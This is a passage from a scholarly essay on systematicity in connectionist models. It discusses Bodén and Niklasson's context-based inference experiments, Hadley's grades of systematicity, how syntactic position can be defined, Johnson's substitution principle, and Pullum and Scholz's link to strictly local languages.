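The longer article examined what the architecture does when the training set supports two different answers. Niklasson and Bodén summarise its simulations in the 1999 paper. The training sets, D1 and D2, are networks of class memberships among abstract objects, some with a property (P+) and some without it (P−). In D2, for instance, A5 belongs to A4, which lacks the property, but also to A2, which belongs to A1, which has it. The path from A5 to P− has two links, and the path to P+ has three.

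Bodén and Niklasson trained the architecture 30 times on each set with contextual feedback and 30 times without it. Each encoder had three hidden units, and each run made 10,000 passes through the training set. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the network assigned each answer.

| Training set | Object | With feedback: P+ | With feedback: P− | Without feedback: P+ | Without feedback: P− |
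|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A5 | 30 | 70 | 37 | 63 |
| D1 | B5 | 77 | 23 | 62 | 38 |
| D2 | A5 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| D2 | B5 | 43 | 57 | 13 | 87 |
| D2 | C1 | 20 | 80 | 47 | 53 |

(The figures 62 and 38 are probably a misprint, since 19 runs out of 30 would be 63%.)

Niklasson and Bodén conclude that the architecture generally favours the shortest path and that feedback strengthens this tendency. For A5 in D2, feedback raised the share of runs that followed the shorter path from 80% to 90%. B5 in D2 has two paths of equal length, one to each answer. Without feedback the networks strongly favoured P−, but with feedback they split almost evenly between the two answers.

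The result for C1 requires a different explanation. Niklasson and Bodén compare it to an extended version of the Nixon diamond, a puzzle about conflicting defaults. In this version, Nixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a colonel. Quakers are pacifists, but Republicans and colonels are not. Since most of these groups are not pacifists, one might conclude that Nixon is not one either. With feedback, 80% of the networks gave the corresponding answer for C1, compared with 53% without it.

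These effects of feedback are less certain than they look from the percentages. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for B5 in D2. The probability for C1 is about 5%, and the other three differences could easily be due to chance. With five comparisons, one result at the 2% level is only modest evidence.

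The variation between runs also matters for the theory, because it shows that the training context influenced the content of A5 but did not determine it. In D1 with feedback, 21 networks assigned P− to A5 and nine assigned P+, although all 30 had the same design and training set and presumably differed only in their random starting weights. The even split for B5 does not mean that any one network represented the evidence as balanced, since each network gave a single answer and the balance appears only across networks. A person with the same evidence might say that the question has no clear answer.

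Bodén and Niklasson's scoring method raises a further difficulty. They measured the distance between the inference network's output and the vectors for the two possible answers, and chose the nearer one. In the first run on D1, the output for A5 was much closer to the vector for P− (0.116) than to the vector for P+ (1.300). But their theory defines content by the regions that the weights mark out, and the nearest vector can lie in a different region from the output. Niklasson and Bodén admit that the method can mislead, but reply that it favours neither answer, so an average over many runs should be objective. This defends the comparison between P+ and P−, although the percentages still measure distance rather than content as the theory defines it.

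### What kind of content?

According to Hadley, Bodén and Niklasson believed that their experiments showed a context-based kind of semantic systematicity and met both Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and Hadley's own "to the degree that reality permits". Hadley (2004) rejected this in *On The Proper Treatment of Semantic Systematicity*, arguing that their case depends on equivocation over the phrases "semantic content" and "novel test sentences", and that their account of context-sensitive meaning is seriously confused.

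Equivocation means changing the sense of a term partway through an argument. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of someone who concludes that feathers cannot be dark, because feathers are light and light things are not dark. "Semantic content" can also be used equivocally. It can mean the region in which a vector lies, and hence what the network's weights extract from it, or it can mean what a sentence says about the world. "Tweety can fly", for example, is about a particular bird and is true or false depending on whether that bird can fly. Hadley's definition of semantic systematicity concerns meaning in this ordinary sense, and his 2004 condition requires a sentence's representation to constrain the situations in which the sentence would be true.

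Changing the labels shows the difference between the two senses. Suppose we rename Bird "mammal", Penguin "whale" and Fly "walk on land", and rename the other items to match. The patterns in the training set stay the same, so the weights and vectors do too, but the network now answers questions about whales. The content that its weights extract therefore cannot be specifically about birds. This is especially clear with D1 and D2, because A5 and P+ have no subject matter.

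This supports Hadley's charge, but not against everything that Bodén and Niklasson wrote. In the 1999 paper they said openly that the meanings their network assigned were "somewhat different" from those Hadley had defined. Someone who announces a new sense of a word and keeps to it is not equivocating. Bodén and Niklasson equivocated only if they presented success in the new sense as an answer to Hadley's challenge, which used the old one, as Hadley says they did.

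Bodén and Niklasson could also point out that the labels in Hadley and Hayward's network can be changed in the same way. Its node for JANE would behave the same if the experimenters had called it FIDO. O'Reilly and colleagues similarly complain that the smallest symbols in symbol systems generally are meaningless until something connects them to the world. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and it affects structured symbols as much as vectors.

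Even so, Hadley and Hayward's output distinguishes "Pat loves Mary" from "Mary loves Pat", and the birds example never tests such a distinction. Each of its assertions involves one object and one ability, so there are never two objects that could exchange roles. Success with Ernie and Tweety therefore provides no evidence that the architecture would represent who did what to whom. Pollack had shown that RAAMs can store such structures, and a larger experiment could have included them.

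The definition of content also gives no way to identify mistakes. If the content of a vector is whatever the weights extract from it, then the vector for a new penguin that the network classes as flying has that content, and nothing in the definition makes the result wrong. Niklasson and Bodén put "correct" in quotation marks when they describe the region where the network draws the right conclusions about penguins. To call the other conclusions incorrect, they need a standard from outside the weights. The obvious candidate is the training set, which includes the information that penguins cannot fly and that the new bird is a penguin.

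That standard works for Tweety, but it leaves the meaning of B5 in D2 undecided, because the two paths have the same length. Someone must first decide whether path length, the number of categories or some other principle determines the appropriate meaning. Bodén and Niklasson's definition therefore requires someone to decide which conclusion a set of examples supports, just as Hadley's required the experimenter to decide what a sentence means.

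### Were the test sentences new?

The tests on Ernie and Tweety do not meet Hadley and Hayward's standard of novelty, which requires a word to appear in a new syntactic position. The assertions encoder's training set already included (Ernie Fly) and (Tweety Fly), along with both possible answers for each, and Ernie and Tweety occupy the same position in those assertions as Bird, Sparrow and Penguin. The tests therefore put no object in a new position, and did not even require the encoder to form a new combination.

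Only the step from question to answer was new. The inference network had trained on (Sparrow Fly) and its answer but had never produced an answer for Ernie. This is a real generalisation. The assertions encoder's training did not reveal the answer, because Niklasson and Bodén included ((Ernie Fly) Can) and ((Ernie Fly) Cannot) equally.

The test is roughly comparable to Hadley's weak grade, in which the words are familiar in their positions and only their combination is new. The comparison is loose because in Ernie's case the familiar question and answer are already complete assertions, and the network only has to connect them. Since Hadley's semantic systematicity includes strong systematicity, the birds example would not satisfy his definition even if everyone accepted regions of vector space as meanings. His objection about "novel test sentences" is therefore stronger than his objection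 about "semantic content". Bodén and Niklasson can choose a different definition of meaning, but their test puts no words in new positions, so they cannot use it to answer his challenge about new positions.

Niklasson and Bodén could have made the test harder without changing the architecture, for example by training the objects encoder on Tweety's class but leaving every assertion about Tweety out of the assertions encoder's training set. (Tweety Fly) would then have been a new combination for both later networks. If the regions work as they describe, the vector for Tweety should still lead to the right conclusion in most runs.

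It would be unreasonable to leave Tweety out of the objects encoder's training as well. Its localist code would then reach the encoder through untrained weights, and nothing would place its vector among those of the penguins. The account of regions applies to a new penguin only after the network has learned that it is a penguin. This is a smaller concession than the one Niklasson and van Gelder needed in 1994, when they supplied the code for s themselves, because here the network learns its vectors from facts about the domain in the training set.

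### The comparison with latent semantic analysis

Hadley found the same confusions about context and meaning in some publications on latent semantic analysis (LSA). This method counts how often each word occurs in each of many documents, then compresses the resulting table to give every word a vector. Words that occur in similar documents receive similar vectors, even if they never occur together. Kamp, Lenci and Pustejovsky describe LSA as one of a family of methods based on the assumption that a word's distribution across contexts plays a key role in characterising its meaning.

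Mitchell notes in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (2011) that these methods have reached human-level performance on synonym tests and can model people's judgements of how similar two words are. They also capture some syntax. Frank trained a network on sentences from the British National Corpus, starting with vectors for 7,754 words based on how often each word occurred directly before or after the others. Words of the same syntactic category tended to have similar vectors, although he had not labelled any of the categories.

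But two words can occur in similar contexts and still differ in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, yet they occur in many of the same sentences. Their vectors can place both among the adjectives for temperature without determining which one is true of a particular cup of tea. The position of a word's vector is evidence about the word's meaning rather than the whole of that meaning.

The birds example shows this problem on a small scale. When the assertions encoder decodes the second part of an assertion, Fly and Cannot are in the same region and Can is in the opposite one. Fly and Cannot do not have similar meanings. They share a region because of how training arranged three items in a space with only two coordinates, so we can't infer anything about flying or inability from their closeness.

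Bodén and Niklasson have a partial defence, because their definition makes meaning depend on what the weights do with a vector, not on its closeness to other vectors. The inference network treats assertions about penguins and sparrows differently even though both concern birds. An LSA vector has no such operations attached until someone adds a rule for comparing or using vectors. Scoring D1 and D2 by distance weakens Bodén and Niklasson's defence.

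### The best case for context-based systematicity

Bodén and Niklasson would do best to drop the claim that they met Hadley's challenge and defend a different one. On this view, a network is systematic with respect to its training context if it draws the same kind of conclusion about objects that have the same place in that context. If it can infer that Ernie flies, it should be able to infer that any other sparrow without exceptional features flies too. This kind of systematicity does not require the vectors to refer to real birds, and it allows two sentences with the same form to support opposite conclusions.

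The diagrams are the best evidence for this proposal. Hadley's weak and strong grades are based on a network's successes, regardless of how it achieved them. Niklasson and Bodén could trace why (Tweety Fly) leads to Cannot and predict which penguins the network would misclassify. Their approach thus explains failures as well as successes, at least when the vectors have only two coordinates.

Bodén and Niklasson's account also fits some facts about human reasoning. O'Reilly and colleagues cite the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cases they must check to see whether a rule holds. People do this easily when the rule is that only those over 21 may drink, but their performance drops dramatically when the same task is abstract. The scientists who had trouble with abstract modus tollens showed a similar pattern. A theory on which inference depends on past training naturally explains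 both results, although Bodén and Niklasson did not model either task.

However, Phillips's objection to explaining systematicity by similar codes, an approach he called "first-order connectionism", still applies. The birds example depends on similarity because training has already moved Tweety into the region for penguins. A network with fixed weights and one stored vector per object has no obvious way to do what Phillips and Halford's participants did with meaningless strings.

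Niklasson and Bodén proposed testing their argument by asking people to reason about D1 and D2. They wrote that this would be easy, and that a significant difference from the network's performance would be "quite damaging" to their argument. The experiment would need to compare more than averages. If 43% of people chose P+ for B5 and 57% chose P−, the averages would match the networks' exactly. But if most of those people also said that they were guessing, they would have noticed that the evidence was balanced, which none of the 30 networks had any way to express.

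## How the definitions depend on a theory of syntax

Bodén and Niklasson's test could not meet Hadley's challenge because it put no object in a new position. Any such judgement requires a list of positions and a way to tell which words may fill them, which Hadley's definitions rely on but do not provide.

### The grades as a schema

Let *W* be the set of words in a language and *P* the set of positions that a word can fill. The pair (*w*, *p*) stands for the word *w* in position *p*, for example ("Mary", object). The grammar permits a set *A* of these pairs. The set *T* of trained pairs contains those that occur in at least one training sentence.

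Hadley's two main grades then depend on which pairs a new test sentence contains:

- In a test of weak systematicity, every pair in the sentence belongs to *T*.
- In a test of strong systematicity, every pair belongs to *A*, but at least one does not belong to *T*.

A corpus is representative when *T* = *A*. A test of quasi-systematicity contains an embedded sentence whose pairs all occur in simple training sentences. Semantic systematicity uses the same test sentences as strong systematicity and adds a condition on the network's output. The schema leaves out some of Hadley's conditions, such as how much of the vocabulary must be missing from some position, but it shows where the definitions need a grammar.

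A corpus is only a list of word strings. Finding *T* requires parsing each string and assigning a position to every word. Finding *A* also requires knowing about sentences outside the corpus. If we counted only the pairs in the corpus as permitted, *A* would equal *T*, every corpus would be representative, and no sentence could test strong systematicity.

Suppose "Mary" and "he" both occur in training, but only as subjects. "Pat loves Mary" is then a fair test of strong systematicity, because "Mary" is missing from object position only by chance. "Pat loves he" is not a fair test, because English requires "him" there. A learner might work this out from sentences where "him" is the object. But a network that simply extended "he" to object position would be making the same generalisation that meets Hadley's definition when the word is "Mary".

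### One corpus and three kinds of position

In this invented example, an experimenter trains a network on "Mary sees John", "John sees Mary" and "Mary sees Bill", then tests it on "Bill sees Mary", "Bill is seen by Mary" and "John knows Mary sees Bill". Hadley does not allow new words in a test, so the training corpus also includes "Ann is seen by Sue" and "Ann knows Sue sees Ann", which introduce the missing words without using Mary, John or Bill.

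If a position is a grammatical role, "Bill" has been an object but never a subject. "Bill sees Mary" and "Bill is seen by Mary" both make it a subject, so both test strong systematicity. In "John knows Mary sees Bill", each name has a role it already had in simple sentences, so it tests quasi-systematicity.

If a position is a semantic role, the passive sentence gets a different grade. Mary is the one who sees and Bill is the one seen, as in "Mary sees Bill", so neither name fills a new role. The grade of the sentence about John's knowledge then depends on whether knowing and seeing give their subjects the same role. If they do, the sentence tests quasi-systematicity. If the knower has a separate role, only Ann has filled it in training, so the sentence tests strong systematicity.

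If a word's position is its place in the string, counted from the first word, "Bill" appears only in third position in the training sentences. It comes first in two of the test sentences and fifth in the other, so all three test strong systematicity.

| Test sentence | Grammatical role | Semantic role | Place in the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill sees Mary | strong | strong | strong |
| Bill is seen by Mary | strong | weak | strong |
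| John knows Mary sees Bill | quasi- | quasi- or strong | strong |

These grades apply to the test sentences. To grade the network itself, the experimenter would also need a representative corpus, but this one has a gap at "Bill".

"Bill sees Mary" receives the same grade in every column, but a coarser list of positions would change its grade too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's pattern for such sentences, NP Vt NP, uses one category for both subjects and objects. If a position is any place for a noun phrase, "Bill" has already filled it, and the test is weak. A very fine list would instead make many of the tests that Hadley calls weak into strong ones. If the object of "sees" and the object of "loves" are different positions, a familiar object is in a new position whenever it follows a familiar verb for the first time. Hadley's grades therefore need a list of intermediate fineness, and the corpus doesn't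 determine which one.

### What experimenters have meant by position

Christiansen points out that "syntactic position" is not a standard term in linguistics, so he had to infer Hadley's meaning from his examples. In these examples, a verb's subject, direct object and indirect object are different positions. Each position is defined relative to its clause, so embedding the clause in another does not change it.

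Christiansen and Chater proposed a more general definition based on phrase-structure trees. A word's position is its place in the structure of the smallest sentence or verb phrase that contains it, however deeply that unit is embedded. Any smaller sentence or verb phrase inside the unit is left unanalysed. In "Bill thinks John loves Mary", "Mary" is the noun phrase in a verb phrase of the form V NP, and "thinks" is the verb in a verb phrase of the form V S.

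This is far more precise than Hadley's wording, but it depends on choices that might differ under another grammar. "Book" is a direct object in both "Pat reads the book" and "Pat puts the book on the table". Under the tree definition, its position differs between the two sentences, because only the second verb phrase includes a phrase about location. For a network that has met "book" only in sentences of the first kind, the second kind is therefore a strong test under the tree definition, but a weak test if positions are grammatical roles. Christiansen says that he and Chater could have used another linguistic framework equally well. He also concedes that capturing the full complexity of natural language might require further formalisation within one framework, which would reduce compatibility with the others.

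A short list of grammatical roles is not enough to decide whether a word is in a new position, as conjunctions and genitives show. In training, Christiansen had kept "boy" out of conjunctions and "girls" out of genitives. Hadley accepted in a personal communication that success with these words might provide single instances of strong systematicity. But "boy" had been a subject in training, and in "John and boy" it is part of the subject. We can't tell from the roles of subject and object alone whether this is a new position, though it is new under the tree definition.

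Christiansen did not always keep to this definition. After "Mary's girls", his network gave some activity to the plural genitive marker, the ending in "girls'". He described this as predicting the marker in a new position because it had never followed "girls" before. Under the tree definition, however, a position does not depend on which noun is next to it, and the marker had followed plural nouns many times. "Girls" was in a new position, since it had never followed a genitive, but the prediction of the marker was a new combination of the kind that Hadley's weak grade covers.

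Frank (2006), in *Strong Systematicity in Sentence Processing by an Echo State Network*, agreed that Hadley's positions lacked a proper definition and took them to be the roles of subject and object. He trained an echo state network on sentences in which female nouns appeared only as subjects and male nouns only as objects. But a noun can have both roles. In "girls that woman likes see boys", "girls" is the subject of "see" and the object of "likes". Frank settled such cases by word order, counting a noun directly after a verb as an object and every other noun as a subject.

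Frank tested ten networks on 1,600 sentences that reversed the male and female roles, such as "boy likes girls that see woman". He compared their predictions with those of a hypothetical network that had learned the training sentences perfectly but could not generalise. Only 0.38% of the individual scores were worse than this baseline. Performance was weakest on verbs that came after both a singular and a plural noun and had to agree with the right one. Frank concluded that the networks showed strong systematicity, though by no means perfectly.

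This grade depends on his word-order rule. As in Brakel and Frank's experiment, males could already be agents in a relative clause. Females could also be patients, as in "women that cats like see boys". The test sentences therefore gave neither group a new semantic role. They did put nouns in new positions, because no training sentence had started with a male noun or had a female noun straight after a verb. The networks' success is good evidence that they generalised across word order, but weaker evidence that they could extend a noun from one semantic role to another.

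### Do longer sentences contain new positions?

Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity, on the grounds that a sentence of a length not found in training must contain at least one word in a new syntactic position.

This does not follow on Hadley's clause-relative reading. Suppose the training corpus contains "John knows that Mary loves Pat" and the test sentence is "John knows that John knows that Mary loves Pat". The test sentence is longer, but "John" is still the subject of "knows", "Mary" the subject of "loves", and "Pat" the object of "loves". Vegner and colleagues use this reading themselves when they define quasi-systematicity, where they treat a word as having the same position in an embedded clause as in a simple sentence.

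Their claim does hold for longer sentences if "position" means a place in the string. If the longest training sentence has six words, the seventh word of any longer sentence is in a new position.

One might instead define a word's position by the whole path from the top of the tree to the word, so that the object of an embedded clause differs from the object of a main clause. Deeper embedding would then create new positions, but a longer sentence would not always do so. Suppose a network has trained on "cats that run chase dogs" and "cats chase dogs that run". The sentence "cats that run chase dogs that run" is two words longer than either, but each word is in a position it has occupied in training.

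The conjecture does hold under Hadley's 1992 wording, but only because that wording includes a separate condition on the structure of whole sentences. This condition excludes the longer sentence about cats and dogs, even though none of the sentence's words is in a new position.

The same ambiguity affects how Vegner and colleagues grade modern test sets. SCAN, by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, requires a network to translate artificial commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. One of its tests uses commands whose action sequences are longer than any in training. Vegner and colleagues say this test requires at least quasi-systematicity because it tests productivity. But only the output has to be longer. "Jump thrice" has the same number of words as "jump twice" and produces one more action.

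SCAN's grammar also has no recursion, so it produces none of the embedded sentences that Hadley's definition of quasi-systematicity requires. Vegner and colleagues reply that a model might still use recursion internally. That is possible, but Hadley grades a test by comparing its sentences with the training corpus, not by examining the model's mechanism.

In another test set, COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulae. Vegner and colleagues say that the test sentences with deeper recursion than any in training require strong systematicity. In one test from a third set, PCFG SET, the network carries out string-editing instructions with nine or more operations, after training on instructions with up to eight. Yet they grade this similar test as requiring at least quasi-systematicity, and perhaps strong systematicity in some cases. If positions are defined relative to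 the clause, or to the individual operation, added depth alone never requires strong systematicity.

Vegner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly assumes phrase-structure grammar and that other theories of syntax may reveal further dimensions of systematicity. Even within phrase-structure grammar, the ambiguity remains, because the clause-relative and whole-path readings use the same trees.

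### Johnson's principle (S)

A complete grammar would supply the missing list of positions, but the philosopher Kent Johnson argued that it would also show that English is not systematic. In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson (2004) begins with a definition by another philosopher, Robert Cummins. Cummins calls a system systematic if, whenever it can process a sentence, it can also process that sentence's systematic variants. A variant rearranges the sentence's constituents or, in a stronger version of the definition, replaces a constituent with another of the same grammatical category.

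Johnson adopted the stronger version and replaced the ability to process a sentence with the question of whether the sentence is grammatical. In slightly simplified form, his principle reads:

(S) If *A* and *B* belong to the same linguistic kind, then for every context *C*, *C* forms a sentence with *A* if and only if it forms a sentence with *B* in the same way.

For example, if "John" and "Mary" are of the same kind, "John sings" is a sentence only if "Mary sings" is too. In the schema, this means that all words of one kind have the same permitted positions. This would justify Hadley's strong tests, because a learner who knew that "Mary" was a noun could safely put it wherever other nouns go. Theorems on substitution show that principles of this form also limit which kinds of language can satisfy them.

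(S) is equivalent to the rule that if *A* can occur in some context where *B* cannot, then *A* and *B* belong to different kinds. A single pair of words can therefore refute (S) for any category that contains both. Johnson gives examples from all the categories that philosophers usually mention in this debate.

| Category | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | John put his gear down | John stowed his gear down |
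| Verb | John stowed his gear | John put his gear |
| Verb | Alice showed Martha the book | Alice described Martha the book |
| Quantifier | The men each read the book carefully | The men every read the book carefully |
| Quantifier | almost every apple | almost each apple |
| Adjective | The basket is full | John is fond |

The exceptions have different sources. "Put" requires a phrase that says where the thing went, but "stow" does not, even though anything stowed must be stowed somewhere. Johnson attributes this difference largely to syntax. The difference between "drench" and "throw" comes from meaning. One can drench flowers with water but not drench water onto flowers, because "drench" describes the final state of the flowers, not how the water got there. The difference between "show" and "describe" comes from sound. Roughly, verbs with stress on the first syllable can take two objects,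 so one can tell Martha a story but not "report the police the accident".

Even names, the standard examples of systematicity, can change form with their grammatical role. In Attic Greek, "Socrates loves Xanthippe" is "ho Socrates philei ten Xanthippen", while "Xanthippe loves Socrates" is "he Xanthippe philei ton Socraten", so both the names and their articles change. The two sentences contain the same words only if "Socrates" and "Socraten" count as forms of a single word. The set *W* therefore also depends on a theory of grammar, as does the choice between treating "sees" and "seen" as one verb or two.

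### Boil, eat and cook

One can defend (S) by dividing the categories more finely. If "put" and "stow" behave differently, they belong to different categories, and (S) can still be true of those smaller categories. Repeating this for every difference eventually sorts all words into categories whose members behave identically.

Johnson objects that such groups make (S) true by construction. One could just as well sort words by whether someone called Sally likes them, and generalisations about Sally's groups would be true merely because of how one had defined the groups. For (S) to be informative about English, its kinds must have some independent use in linguistics. He uses the verbs "boil", "eat" and "cook" to argue that the finer groups have none.

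| Verb | With an object | With the object as subject | With the object left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| boil | Mary boiled the meat | The meat boiled | not possible |
| eat | Mary ate the meat | not possible | Mary ate |
| cook | Mary cooked the meat | The meat cooked | Mary cooked |

("Mary boiled" is possible if Mary herself is boiling, but not if she is boiling something else.)

Two kinds of verb explain this pattern. Causative verbs describe causing a change in something, and the thing that changes can also be the subject. With object-deletion verbs, speakers can leave the object unstated. "Boil" is causative, "eat" is an object-deletion verb, and "cook" is both.

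The finer division would put each of the three verbs into a separate kind. This would leave unexplained why "cook" behaves like "boil" in one construction and like "eat" in another. Since the two overlapping kinds explain everything that the three separate ones do, Johnson concludes that linguists have no reason to recognise the separate ones. He compares "cook" to a gold sphere, which has some properties because it is gold and others because it is spherical, so no science needs a special kind for gold spheres.

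The argument is convincing because each additional yes-or-no property that matters can double the number of verb groups. Ten independent properties could divide the verbs into as many as 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 groups. A learner that treated these groups as unrelated could apply what it knew about one verb only to the few others in the same group, so it would lose most of the generalisation that systematicity was supposed to describe.

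### Two attempts to repair the principle

If words belong to several overlapping kinds, (S) could apply only to words that share all of them:

(S′) If *A* and *B* belong to all the same linguistic kinds, then every context that forms a sentence with one forms a sentence with the other.

Johnson calls this a tautology. A word's linguistic kinds are supposed to account for all of its grammatical behaviour, so two words that belong to all the same kinds cannot behave differently.

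This inference is hasty by Johnson's own standard. He had insisted that the kinds come from linguistic theory, not from a stipulation that makes the principle true. If they do, whether they account for everything a word does is an empirical question. A verb might have a peculiarity that follows from none of its kinds and that speakers learn separately, in which case (S′) would be false. Even as an empirical claim, though, (S′) would be of little use for grading networks. An experimenter could apply it only to words that share every relevant syntactic, semantic and phonological kind, and would need to know all those kinds in advance.

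Johnson's other attempt makes the principle depend on the context:

(S″) If *A* and *B* belong to kind *X*, and *C* is an *X*-type context, then *C* forms a sentence with *A* if and only if it forms one with *B*.

Both "put" and "stow" fit "John ... his gear under the bed", which is a context for transitive verbs, but only "stow" fits "John ... his gear", which is a context for transitive verbs that need no location. If we classify contexts by the words that fit them, however, (S″) becomes trivially true, because any word that doesn't fit a context is counted as the wrong kind of word for it.

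(S″) is false if we instead use the established categories of linguistics. "Show" and "describe" both belong to the syntactic category that the double-object construction requires, but "describe" cannot occur there because of how it sounds. A word's behaviour can therefore also depend on other kinds it belongs to, such as phonological ones, which exclude it from contexts that its syntactic category allows.

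### What follows for tests of networks

Johnson imagines a network that accepts "John shot Sue", "Sue shot John", "John loves Sue" and even "Shot loves John", but rejects "Sue loves John". The network has clearly not learned English, but there is a way of sorting its words into kinds that makes its judgements perfectly systematic. It may therefore have learned a systematic language other than English. If so, Johnson concludes, the challenge to connectionists is to explain how a network could learn English, and systematicity adds nothing to that challenge.

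Hadley's tests partly avoid this problem because the experimenter fixes the target language in advance. If "Sue loves John" belongs to that language, a network that rejects it fails, even if its judgements fit another language. Every grade is therefore relative to a grammar. The same network can be strongly systematic under a grammar that allows "Sue" as an object and overgeneralise under one that does not.

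In most of the experiments, the experimenter also wrote the grammar. Frank's training grammar lists its nouns and verbs, and he obtained the full language by removing the restrictions on male and female nouns. It is clear which pairs such a language permits, except in cases such as nouns with relative clauses. The difficulty returns when someone uses the result to compare a network with people, because people learn languages that have verbs like "put" and "describe" and a grammar that no experimenter wrote.

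### Understanding ungrammatical sentences

Johnson's step from processing to grammaticality is the most vulnerable part of his argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with what people can understand, and anyone who understands "Alice showed Martha the book" also understands the ungrammatical "Alice described Martha the book". Johnson knows that such strings can have clear meanings, but he excludes them because they are not part of English. If systematicity concerns understanding, many of his examples are not counterexamples.

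Hadley lets a network succeed by either recognising or interpreting a sentence, and Johnson's examples show that the two can differ. A network that accepts "Alice described Martha the book" as English is mistaken, because it has extended "describe" to a position that the grammar forbids. If a network instead interprets the sentence to mean that Alice described the book to Martha, it has done what people do. This is a form of semantic generalisation, but Hadley's definitions do not grade it because the test sentence is not a permitted one.

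Fodor and Pylyshyn could also say that thought is systematic even if English has quirks. Johnson replies that the evidence for this usually comes from language. Because the sentence "Mary loves John" rearranges "John loves Mary", people infer that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If there is a language of thought, it might have unexpected restrictions, as every natural language does. Johnson offers a possible exception to Cummins's suggestion that anyone who can imagine two objects can imagine them with their locations switched. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts that he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box.

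These arguments weaken the support for the systematicity of thought, but they do not show that thought is unsystematic. The box example depends on size rather than on any restriction on how thoughts combine. Someone who cannot picture the reversed scene can still understand the sentence about it well enough to know that the scene is impossible.

### Limiting systematicity to some categories

Johnson thinks the most promising repair is to limit the relevant kinds or constructions, but he cannot see how to justify any particular limit. In *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, Werning (2005) proposes a limit from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Two expressions belong to the same semantic category if either can replace the other in every unambiguous, meaningful context without producing nonsense. "Mary loves John" has a systematic variant because "Mary" and "John" probably belong to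 the same category. "Mary loves ice cream" has none, because "ice cream" belongs to a different category and "Ice cream loves Mary" is, in Werning's view, ungrammatical.

Werning's proposal explains why the standard examples work, but it is open to Johnson's triviality objection. Husserl defined his categories by substitution, so it follows from the definition that members of one category can replace each other. The proposal makes a prediction only if someone can identify the categories in another way, for example by whether words refer to living things. Werning is not certain that "Mary" and "John" belong to the same category. He can think of no context that accepts only one of them, but no one can check every context.

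His judgement about "Ice cream loves Mary" is also open to question. Many people would call the sentence grammatical but absurd, since they know what it would mean for it to be true. Suppose "ice cream" has occurred in training only as an object. "Ice cream loves Mary" is then a legitimate test of Hadley's strong systematicity if the sentence is merely absurd, but not if it is ungrammatical. An experimenter also cannot exclude "ice cream" from subject position, because "Ice cream melts" is an ordinary sentence. Excluding it only as the subject of "loves" would make positions specific to verbs, or at least to groups of verbs, and so change the grades of other tests.

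Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, doubt that fixed categories are the right starting point. They say no test for nouns, verbs, subjects or objects works in every language. On their account, speakers learn a large network of constructions, which pair a form with a function and have slots that limit what can fill them. The slot before "ago" normally takes a period of time, but people also understand "three rest stops ago" because the construction leads them to treat the stops as a measure of time.

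If Weissweiler and colleagues are right, *P* contains the slots of a great many constructions, and *A* is not a simple list, because context can make an unusual filler acceptable and people's judgements come in degrees. The strength of a test could then depend on how well a word suits its new slot. Their account does not rule out a general subject slot in English, since it allows fully abstract patterns as a limiting case.

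They also criticise tests like COGS for relying on the assumption that words keep their meanings when they change places. If "mosquitoes" replaces "the cat" in "the cat loves the girl", the sentence describes a different sort of love. This is a reasonable warning about what counts as an appropriate meaning in Hadley's semantic systematicity. But the mosquitoes still love and the girl is still loved, so the substitution preserves their roles even if it changes the exact meaning of the verb.

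Johnson sets four conditions for an acceptable theory of systematicity:

- It must respect the way linguistic kinds are actually organised, including their overlaps.
- It must make systematicity a contingent property, which a language or model could lack.
- If it considers only some kinds or constructions, it must give a reason for choosing them.
- It must remain useful for whatever purpose the theorist has in mind.

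A version of Hadley's strong grade limited to ordinary nouns as subjects and objects comes close to meeting these requirements. Linguists recognise nouns as a kind for reasons unrelated to systematicity, and the limit can exclude pronouns, which change form between the two positions. Not every learner has the property, since Phillips's networks failed to extend names to new positions. Nouns are also a reasonable choice because people learn many of them from a few examples and then use them freely, whereas the evidence for verbs is mixed. The restricted version still covers "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the kind of case on which Fodor and Pylyshyn built their argument. It does not cover verbs such as "put" and "describe", where a learner who extends each word to every position open to similar words will often be wrong.

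## Defining systematicity by substitution, and the link to context-free languages

Johnson argued that English words of the same kind cannot always replace one another. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum and the philosopher Barbara Scholz endorsed his conclusion in *Systematicity and Natural Language Syntax* (2007) and added a dilemma about what a substitution principle would imply for a whole language.

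On one reading, the principle is so weak that it roughly describes what a narrow associationist psychology can handle, which explains behaviour by learned links between items that occur together. On the other reading, every natural language would have to be context-free, meaning that it could be generated by rules such as S → NP VP, which expand each category in the same way wherever it occurs. Most linguists think some natural languages are not context-free, and Pullum and Scholz doubt that anyone who argued for systematicity meant to claim that they all are.

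Both readings treat a language as a set of strings of words. A substitution criterion specifies which further strings must be in the set if certain strings are. The criterion is defined without reference to networks or training, but a learner that assumes its language meets the criterion will accept whatever strings the criterion adds to the training corpus.

### Exchanging everything after a shared word

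"John loves Mary" and "Pat loves John" share the word "loves". Cutting both sentences after "loves" and swapping the endings gives "John loves John" and "Pat loves Mary". A language is strictly 2-local if this swap always produces sentences, whichever word the two sentences share.

Rogers and Pullum (2011), in *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, define such languages by a list of permitted neighbouring pairs, with extra markers for the start and end of a string. Their example is the language of "ding dong" repeated any number of times, whose list has four pairs: start–ding, ding–dong, dong–ding and dong–end. A string belongs to the language if all its neighbouring pairs are on the list. This definition agrees with the one about exchanging endings. After an exchange, every neighbouring pair in the new string comes from one of the old strings, so a list that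 permits the old strings also permits the new one.

The same idea works for longer blocks. A strictly *k*-local language has a list of permitted blocks of *k* symbols, and two strings can exchange whatever follows a shared run of *k* − 1 symbols. That is, if *u*₁*xv*₁ and *u*₂*xv*₂ are in the language and *x* is *k* − 1 symbols long, then *u*₁*xv*₂ is in it too. Rogers and Pullum call this suffix substitution closure, and a language is strictly local exactly when it has this property for some *k*.

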